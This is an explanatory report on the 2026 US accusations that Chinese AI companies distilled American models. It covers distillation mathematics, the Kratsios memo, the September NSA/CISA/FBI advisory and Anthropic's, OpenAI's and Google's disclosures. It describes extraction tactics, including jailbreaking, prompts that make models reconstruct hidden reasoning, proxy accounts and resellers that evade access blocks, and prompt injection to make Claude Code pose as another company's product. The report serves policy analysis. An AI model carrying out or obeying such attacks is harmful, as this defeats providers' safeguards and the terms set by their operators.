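# The US accusation that Chinese AI companies distilled American models, and the threat of sanctions (2026)

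## What is distillation, and why do AI companies object to it?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In 2026 the United States government accused Chinese AI companies of using it to take the capabilities of leading American models without permission. OpenAI had already complained on February 12, and Anthropic did so eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In an April 23 memo quoted by Newsday, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies. China rejects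 the charge and responded to the July threat by telling Washington to stop politicizing technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

### The companies

The models at issue are OpenAI's GPT models, which run the chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. All four companies are American. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, the September advisory that NSA (2026) announced with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA lists variants of all four models as targets.

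The advisory names six Chinese companies. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 for a cheap model that reasons through problems. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models for text, speech and video. StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM.

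All six have released open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. They sell much of that access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The price depends on the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A request and its answer are together called an exchange.

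### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from those probabilities. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next in existing text more probable. In distillation, the developer instead trains the model, called the student, to match the output of a second model, called the teacher.

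Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, named the method in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The most accurate systems were very large networks, or averages of many networks, which cost too much to run for large numbers of users. Their solution used the probabilities that a trained network gives to wrong answers. For example, a network shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than that of "carrot". The label "BMW" alone doesn't include these relative probabilities.

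The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives token *k* the probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

For example, a text might begin "The train leaves at" and have only three possible continuations. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to "noon", 0.2 to "six" and 0.1 to "dawn". Partway through training, the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

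- "noon": 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236
- "six": 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081
- "dawn": 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069

The sum is about 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero only if the two sets of probabilities were identical. Hinton and colleagues minimized a closely related quantity, the cross-entropy, which here is 0.887. It exceeds the divergence by 0.802, which depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. Each training step then raises or lowers the student's score for every token in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities. The gap is 0.2 for "noon", whose score rises, and 0.1 each for "six" and "dawn", whose scores fall.

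Before matching the two sets of probabilities, Hinton and colleagues also flattened them by dividing the underlying scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely answers count for more in training.

Their test on handwritten digits shows how much a student network can learn from a teacher's probabilities. The teacher, a large network, made 67 errors on the test images. The smaller student made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits still contained hints of what a 3 looks like, since some 2s, for example, look more like a 3 than others do. The student recognized 98.6% of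 the threes in the test after the researchers corrected one number, its baseline score for the answer "3".

### When the developer sees only text

Google owned both networks in those experiments, so the researchers could read the probabilities directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most leading models do not expose these probabilities, so a developer using another company's model through an API usually gets only text.

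Suppose the teacher returns the text "noon". The developer then has to train as if the teacher's probabilities had been 1, 0 and 0. The loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the training step pushes "noon" up by 0.5 and the others down by 0.3 and 0.2. Training on that answer alone would keep lowering the probability of "six" toward zero, although the teacher would have written it one time in five.

If the developer asks the same question many times, "noon" will come back about seven times in ten, "six" twice and "dawn" once. The average push is then 0.2 up for "noon" and 0.1 down for each of the others, the same as with the full probabilities. The developer can therefore still recover the information, but needs more exchanges to do it. Long answers rarely open with the same fifty words twice, however, so at most positions in most answers the student learns from a single draw, which is noisy. This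 is one reason why volume matters so much in the dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, says in *Adversarial Distillation* that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and partly on the computing power available for training.

In machine translation, a developer loses very little by having only the teacher's text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had full access to their teacher but chose to use little of it. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept the best translation it produced for each, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. This discarded nearly all of the teacher's probability distribution. From German into English, the translation that a simple search found accounted for an average of just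 1.3% of the teacher's probability. From English into German, the student still did better than one that matched probabilities word by word, and for a Thai–English pair it did about equally well. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

Translation may make the method look better than it is, because a sentence has a limited range of good translations and a short one leaves little room for error. In a long mathematical solution, the student will sooner or later make a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and the teacher's polished answers don't show how to recover from it. *SODA* (2026), a paper on training from text-only teachers, identifies this as the weakness of plain copying, in which the student imitates the teacher but its own errors go uncorrected.

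### Writing answers, showing reasoning, grading

A developer can put a teacher to work in several ways, and they leave different traces in the student.

The simplest method is to have the teacher model write example answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

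A student model learns more from worked reasoning than from bare answers, at least in mathematics. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, but their owners usually hide this reasoning trace or show users only a summary. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured what the trace contributes. Jiang trained a smaller student on a teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, then repeated the training with the reasoning removed from the same answers. Without the reasoning, the student's score on a set of mathematics competition problems fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its score on programming problems did not fall, presumably because a finished program already contains most of the thinking behind it. Some of the fall in mathematics may have another cause, since the student was already a capable model and thousands of examples that jump straight to the answer could have taught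 it not to work through problems.

A distiller who cannot see a model's original reasoning can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning, but it has the form that training requires.

The teacher can also grade the student's work, which is possibly its most valuable use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. A computer can score a program automatically by running tests, but someone has to judge an essay, a plan or a proof, and human judges are slow and expensive. A strong model can do the judging instead. The student then trains on its own writing and gets only scores from the teacher, so it doesn't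 have to sound like the teacher.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Tencent, tested a careful version of this. For each problem, the teacher compares its own solutions with the student's attempts and writes a list of weighted criteria. It then checks each attempt against the list, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt meets. One problem asked for a whole number *n* that makes *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the first three terms equal *n*(*n*+1)(*n*+2), which is always even, so the total is always odd. One attempt factorized the expression correctly but never gave the argument about odd and even. It met criteria worth 17 of 22 points and scored 0.77. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. It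 scored 0.23, earning 5 points for stating a final answer. When the researchers asked for a single overall mark instead, the two attempts scored 0.70 and 0.55, so the fabricated solution came much closer to the honest one.

The team then trained the same small student in several ways on the same problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics competitions.

| Training | What the teacher supplied | Average score |
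|---|---|---|
| None (the student as it was) | nothing | 15.6% |
| Copying the teacher's answers | text | 17.3% |
| Matching the teacher on the student's own attempts | full probabilities | 32.8% |
| Grading against the teacher's criteria | text | 45.9% |
| The teacher itself | – | 56.5% |

Copying the teacher's text barely helped, but the best result also came from text alone. Withholding a model's probabilities therefore protects it less than it might seem. These results are for one small student in a subject where answers are right or wrong, and both models belonged to the Qwen family, so I would not expect the same gaps elsewhere. But the approach also worked with a closed American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as a text-only teacher. The student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 24.2% to 65.0%.

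### An ordinary practice and a grievance

Companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic acknowledges, in the same post that accuses its Chinese rivals, that the leading laboratories do this to make smaller, cheaper models for customers. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes training separate specialists in fields like mathematics and programming, then merging more than ten of them into one student. The student writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist across the entire vocabulary. DeepSeek uses the divergence in reverse, weighted by the student's probabilities (in the train example, that gives 0.092 instead of 0.085). It can do all this because it has the parameters of every specialist.

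American officials do not object to distillation itself. CISA's announcement of the September advisory, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, calls distillation "a valid training method" that companies can misuse. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* is highly critical of Chinese practice but acknowledges that distillation is good for competition and lets developers with less money benefit from AI. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators defended distillation in much the same way to the Commerce Department in July, and said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to theft.

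AI companies object to distillation done without their permission. The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation authorized when it happens inside one company, or when the teacher is an open model whose license allows it. Anyone who downloads such a model also gets its full output probabilities, so in this one respect the Chinese companies' open-weight releases make better teachers than anything an American company sells through an API. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without its consent. Breaking these terms is different from breaking the law, and Reuters states that distillation is not illegal.

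Anthropic also accuses its rivals of getting access to Claude through fraudulent accounts and proxy resellers, middlemen who sell access to a model in places where its owner does not offer it. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It could make this complaint even if the buyers had never trained a model on Claude's answers.

Competition underlies both. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) set out the owners' economic case in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, which is that a rival who harvests a new model's answers can catch up at a much lower cost, eroding the innovator's lead and weakening the incentive to fund further research. The rival may then sell the student model for less than its teacher, or release it as an open-weight model for anyone to run. Anthropic adds a safety argument, that such a student is unlikely to keep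 the teacher's safeguards. The economic argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of a model's ability a rival can obtain this way. Jiang writes of replicating a model's capabilities for tens of dollars in API fees. AsiaOne reports, more cautiously and I think more accurately, that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power.

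The accusers also differ on which distillation is objectionable. The Frontier Model Forum objects mainly to distillation without permission. Kratsios condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing proprietary technology, which adds scale, secrecy and intent. The Shanghai project may be objectionable by the Forum's standard but not by his. It trained a Chinese company's model on answers from OpenAI's, which OpenAI's terms may well have forbidden, but it used about 5,000 answers and published a paper explaining the method.

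## What did the Trump administration accuse Chinese companies of?

O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, recalls that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke in 2025 of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In 2026 the administration made the accusation its formal position and gradually added detail. Its April memo named no company. In July it accused Moonshot, and in September it accused six companies and listed the American models that each had used.

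### The April memo

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Its formal title is National Science and Technology Memorandum 4, or NSTM-4. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios's claim that the distillers used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. He wrote that they also used jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions, to extract information that the model's owner keeps private.

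Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes Kratsios as conceding that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The harm he described was largely commercial. Foreign companies can release much cheaper products that seem to match American ones "on select benchmarks" (standard sets of test problems). A distiller chooses which questions to ask the teacher model, so it can collect answers in the subjects that well-known benchmarks cover and leave the student model weak elsewhere. Buyers who go by published scores would then overrate the cheaper model.

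He also warned that as American detection improves, companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the reliability of their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This argument is stronger for a company's next model than for its current one, because blocking accounts cuts off the supply of new answers but doesn't affect a model that has finished training.

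*US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (Richman, 2026) reports two more complaints from Kratsios. He wrote that distillers can deliberately remove a model's security protocols and the mechanisms that keep it "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That phrase is close to the wording of Trump's July 2025 order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Kratsios also refused to give distillers credit for publishing their weights, writing that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" if their makers built them through malicious exploitation.

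The memo committed the administration to four steps, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes. The government would

- tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale unauthorized distillation, including who was behind them and what tactics they used;
- help the companies coordinate their defenses with one another;
- work with them on best practices for detecting such campaigns and repairing the damage;
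- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

Most of this was help for the American companies. The promise to explore measures was the only threat to the distillers, and Just Security describes its wording as deliberately open-ended. Lawfare called the memo "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten China's AI labs.

Kratsios named no company in the memo, but the next day the State Department reportedly instructed US diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, when it counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which fits Kratsios's "tens of thousands". Kratsios wrote that the government had information about the campaigns, but outsiders could not tell whether it went beyond what American companies had already made public.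 ASIS International asked the White House for more detail about the threat and received no reply.

### Kimi K3 and the line between legitimate and covert distillation

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, the successor to its K2 model. It was cheaper than the leading American models, and American companies were increasingly choosing cheaper alternatives, according to Axios. For example, Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had already acknowledged that it based its latest product on an earlier Moonshot model.

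Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, also spoke of intellectual property theft. Bessent threatened sanctions, writing that they would be possible when covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft". Read literally, this means that even such an attack may not be theft, and it leaves unclear what would make it theft.

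The timing of the alleged copying matters because Fable 5 was unavailable for part of the period before K3 appeared. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department put Fable 5 under export controls around June 10, and that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. By September Anthropic was selling it again. If Moonshot collected Fable's answers itself, it must have done so before the shutdown or after access returned. That is possible, since a developer can add distilled answers late in a model's training, but the September advisory gives no dates for the collection from Fable.

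Little other evidence was available that week. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether the makers of recent Chinese models had distilled GPT. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint evaluation of K3's skill at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, and placed it significantly below other leading models. This is consistent with Kratsios's remark in April that copies fall short of the original, but a model that was not distilled from Fable could have scored just as low.

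Kratsios combined the accusation with praise for legitimate distillation. The administration wanted American businesses and researchers to keep the benefit of open-weight models, but Axios reports that it had earlier considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List because of the risks of open-source models. Action on those grounds would have been hard to confine to China, since American open-weight models carry many of the same risks. By objecting to how Moonshot had obtained its training data, officials could accuse the company without objecting to open weights, and American developers could keep publishing their models and distilling them into smaller ones.

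A model's weights do not show how its maker obtained the training data. A start-up that downloads a Chinese model therefore cannot tell which side of Kratsios's line the model falls on, and has to rely on what governments and rival companies allege.

The line is also vague. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day before the April memo, said that academics and other outside researchers commonly distill the major companies' models and that people in the field largely accept this within limits. Kratsios did not specify how much distillation is too much, between the few thousand answers of the Shanghai project and the 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts that Anthropic had reported. A company that collected a million answers through an account in its own name and trained a competing model on them would be breaking the American company's terms on a large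 scale, but not covertly. Axios understood the administration to consider a violation of terms enough, but Kratsios's wording covers only covert distillation.

Even with an agreed definition, someone would have to detect unauthorized distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that picking it out from the huge volume of legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

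### The September advisory

The government gave its fullest account on September 8 in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models, and they call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory refers to the April memo, and treats the advisory as the memo's technical companion.

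The table summarizes the allegations. Supervised fine-tuning means training a model on examples of good answers, and agentic work means tasks that a model carries out in several steps using software tools.

| Company | Period alleged | American models named | What the company allegedly took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | For R1 and V3: reasoning, legal work, writing, agentic work, fine-tuning data |
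| Moonshot AI | From at least mid-2025 | Eighteen names, from the same four companies | For Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning data |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | For Qwen: software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | For M2: reasoning traces, software engineering, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning data |
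| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, and five versions of GPT-5 | For Step 4: coding and agentic work |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Claude appears in all six entries, GPT in five, Gemini in three and Grok in two. This may be because Chinese developers wanted Claude's answers most, or because the agencies had the most information from Anthropic, which had already published counts of accounts and exchanges.

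The agencies write the most about DeepSeek. They allege that the company used American models to generate synthetic training data, meaning examples written by a model instead of by people, for V3, its general model, and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. They also accuse DeepSeek, as Anthropic does, of prompting models to write out their reasoning.

Moonshot is accused of taking "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. The entry on Alibaba is less precise. It lists "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet" without version numbers and does not identify the Qwen models that allegedly benefited.

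The agencies allege that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. They infer that the company was watching for new models and had its systems ready. They also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software, and that it tried to make the tool act as if it were a MiniMax product through prompt injection (feeding a model text that it wrongly treats as genuine instructions). Using Claude Code to write company software is not distillation, though it may well break Anthropic's rules on who can use its products.

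StepFun allegedly ran its requests through pools of employees' accounts, with software spreading the load among them.

The most recent accusation is against Z.AI. According to SecureWorld, the agencies allege that it distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, the day of Kratsios's memo, so if the agencies are right, the memo did not deter Z.AI. Axios reported that a June ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed Z.AI's GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost. Kratsios had complained in April of this kind of result, but the ranking alone does not show how Z.AI achieved it.

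### How the companies allegedly got access

According to the agencies, the Chinese companies sent some requests directly to the American companies' APIs and others through cloud providers or aggregators. Aggregators offer many companies' models through one connection and automatically obscure data about who is asking. The agencies say the Chinese companies also used proxy resellers ("transfer stations" in the advisory), which sell access for a fraction of the official price.

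Another method was to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so a team that keeps an account busy all day can pay much less per token than an API customer. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The distillers also checked the quality of the answers to find out whether the provider had started to alter them, which is a defense the agencies recommend to American companies.

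Outsiders can check at least part of this account. A congressional report published a week before the April memo described the resale market, including open-source "relay" tools that intercept and reroute requests to American models. ASIS International writes that vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, openly sold access to Claude, and that top listings showed 50,000 transactions. These sales prove that a market existed, but they don't show who used the answers for training. Most of the buyers may have wanted help with their work.

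### What the agencies allege about the Chinese government

The agencies attribute the campaigns to the companies and say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. They do not allege in the attribution that the government ordered the campaigns. If they used "likely" as US intelligence assessments conventionally do, they meant a probability of 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented the government's awareness as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

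Accusing Beijing of awareness is also a weak charge, because China's Foreign Ministry had publicly called the accusations groundless in April, so Beijing at least knew what American officials believed was happening. The congressional report had gone much further, calling the conduct "state-adjacent, and strategically directed". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* places the agencies' position between awareness and direction, saying that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

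### The $5.6 million

The agencies also dispute the low training cost that helped make DeepSeek famous. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the common claim that DeepSeek trained V3 for about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

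DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure for V3 in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said there that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many people then quoted the figure as the cost of developing the whole model. The agencies are right that this is misleading, but DeepSeek had published the main qualification itself.

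The distilled answers would also have added little to the cost at the prices OpenAI charged. In late 2024 a million tokens of GPT-4o's output cost $10, so ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, less than 2% of the published figure. The agencies presumably use "true cost" to mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data on its own, or some share of what the American companies spent on the teacher models. Either amount could be very large, but the entry on DeepSeek contains no estimate.

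### Weak points in the advisory

The agencies published no logs, account records or sets of prompts that outsiders could use to test the allegations. Their overall count is also very imprecise. They write that six companies made "millions" of exchanges over nearly two years, although Anthropic alone had already reported 16 million by three of them.

Officials may have good reasons for withholding evidence. Just Security notes that the government usually bases sanctions and trade restrictions on undisclosed records, which often include classified intelligence. Some details in the advisory suggest a source beyond the American companies' own records. Anthropic, for example, can see the requests that reach its servers, but it cannot easily see how a Chinese company compares the prices of several providers, or which future model the answers are for. If those details are correct, the agencies may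 have had intelligence from inside the Chinese companies, or information from resellers and published Chinese documents, but readers cannot tell which.

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled all twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list can be checked against the models' public release dates.

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek's own releases |
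|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | Updated V3 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

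The two remaining names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any product OpenAI sold. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Most of the models on the list therefore came out too late to have been used for the original V3 and R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were on sale before V3 and R1 were released. But DeepSeek also used both names for later versions, and the agencies may have meant those. The R1 update of late May 2025, for example, could have drawn on Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews.

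Later versions cannot account for the whole list, though. DeepSeek released no new R1 after GPT-5 appeared, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to the V3 line, and V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, the same day that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, so Sonnet 4.5 could only have contributed to V3.2, released in December. The period given by the agencies ended in mid-2025, before Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

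The agencies do not explain these mismatches in the DeepSeek entry. They may have listed all the American models that DeepSeek used over a longer period, then attached the list to its two best-known products. That would be careless drafting, but the basic allegation could still be true. Even so, readers cannot tell from the entry which American models allegedly contributed to which DeepSeek models. The mismatches also affect the argument about cost, because the $5.6 million was for the original V3, and of the models on the list, only OpenAI's could have supplied data for it.

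Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. The license lets anyone download, modify and commercially use the model, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without an OpenAI account. Training on its answers would count as authorized distillation under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. The entry includes no reason for listing the model among the targets of a malicious campaign.

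The agencies' list also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the campaign, which the agencies date from mid-2025. The agencies may mean GPT-3.5. They also list "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. CyberScoop repeated the resulting total of 18 American models, which is at least one too high. The agencies may have copied the names from a system that routes requests to many models, where a nickname and an official name can appear side by side. If so, the list may show which models Moonshot's staff could access, which is much weaker evidence than a record of which ones they used for training.

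MiniMax's entry has a smaller problem with dates. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, weeks after MiniMax released M2, so MiniMax could only have used Gemini 3 Pro's answers in a later version. The dates for StepFun are consistent, since all nine American models were on sale by the end of 2025. The errors make the advisory's long lists of model names less reliable than their precision suggests, but they do not discredit the whole advisory.

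The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns to infer that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development. Such an effort shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much their models gained from them. Measuring that gain would require knowing what share of a model's training data the answers made up, or how well the model would have performed without them. Just Security, which favors sanctions, had acknowledged in its analysis of the April memo that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese laboratory. The agencies took a firmer position in September without publishing the missing evidence.

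### After the advisory

The advisory came out just before American and Chinese officials were due to hold talks on AI security, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that the talks probably explained the timing. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

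American companies continued to press the authorities about distillation. Martindale (2026) wrote on September 18, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that it is harder to prevent distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model. A developer who buys these conversations needs no account and sends no requests, so the American company sees only the original users. Moonshot could also have obtained answers from Fable 5 this way while Anthropic had the model shut off.

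## What evidence have American AI companies published, and can outsiders check it?

The agencies behind the September advisory withheld their evidence, so outsiders depend mainly on what three American companies have disclosed. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek. Google has counted extraction attempts without saying who made them. Anthropic has named seven Chinese companies and published counts for six of them.

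### OpenAI and Google

In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization, according to OODA Loop.

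OpenAI set out its accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. According to The News, OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways around its access restrictions and reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. It described the conduct as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The quoted passages do not give the number of accounts or exchanges, or explain how OpenAI linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

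OpenAI was more cautious in July, when Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models drew on GPT. OpenAI has its own request logs, so his remark suggests that even a model's owner may need months to work out who has been distilling it. In September the agencies listed GPT models in five of their six entries. Either OpenAI had learned more by then, or the agencies had other sources.

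Google published its report on the same day as OpenAI's memo. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The range of questions suggested to Google that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the attempt at least partly failed.

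Google's report attributes distillation attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without naming any company or country. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* nevertheless lists Google among the companies that accused Chinese rivals in February. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in April that Google had made such an accusation, and cited Google's report. Google may have said more elsewhere, but its report does not support either statement.

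### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's February post covers more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax and over 3.4 million by Moonshot. DeepSeek, the company that American officials mention most, accounted for only about 150,000, or less than 1%, but its requests were unusual. Besides asking for reasoning, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, for use in reinforcement learning, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools.

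On June 10, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic gave its fullest account in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, two days after the government's advisory. In it, Anthropic accuses seven companies, five of which are also in the advisory. The other two are Xiaomi, which makes phones and the MiMo models, and SenseTime, known for its image-recognition software. The table compares the September counts with those from February. Anthropic gave no period for the February figures, so the daily averages cover only the September ones.

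| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
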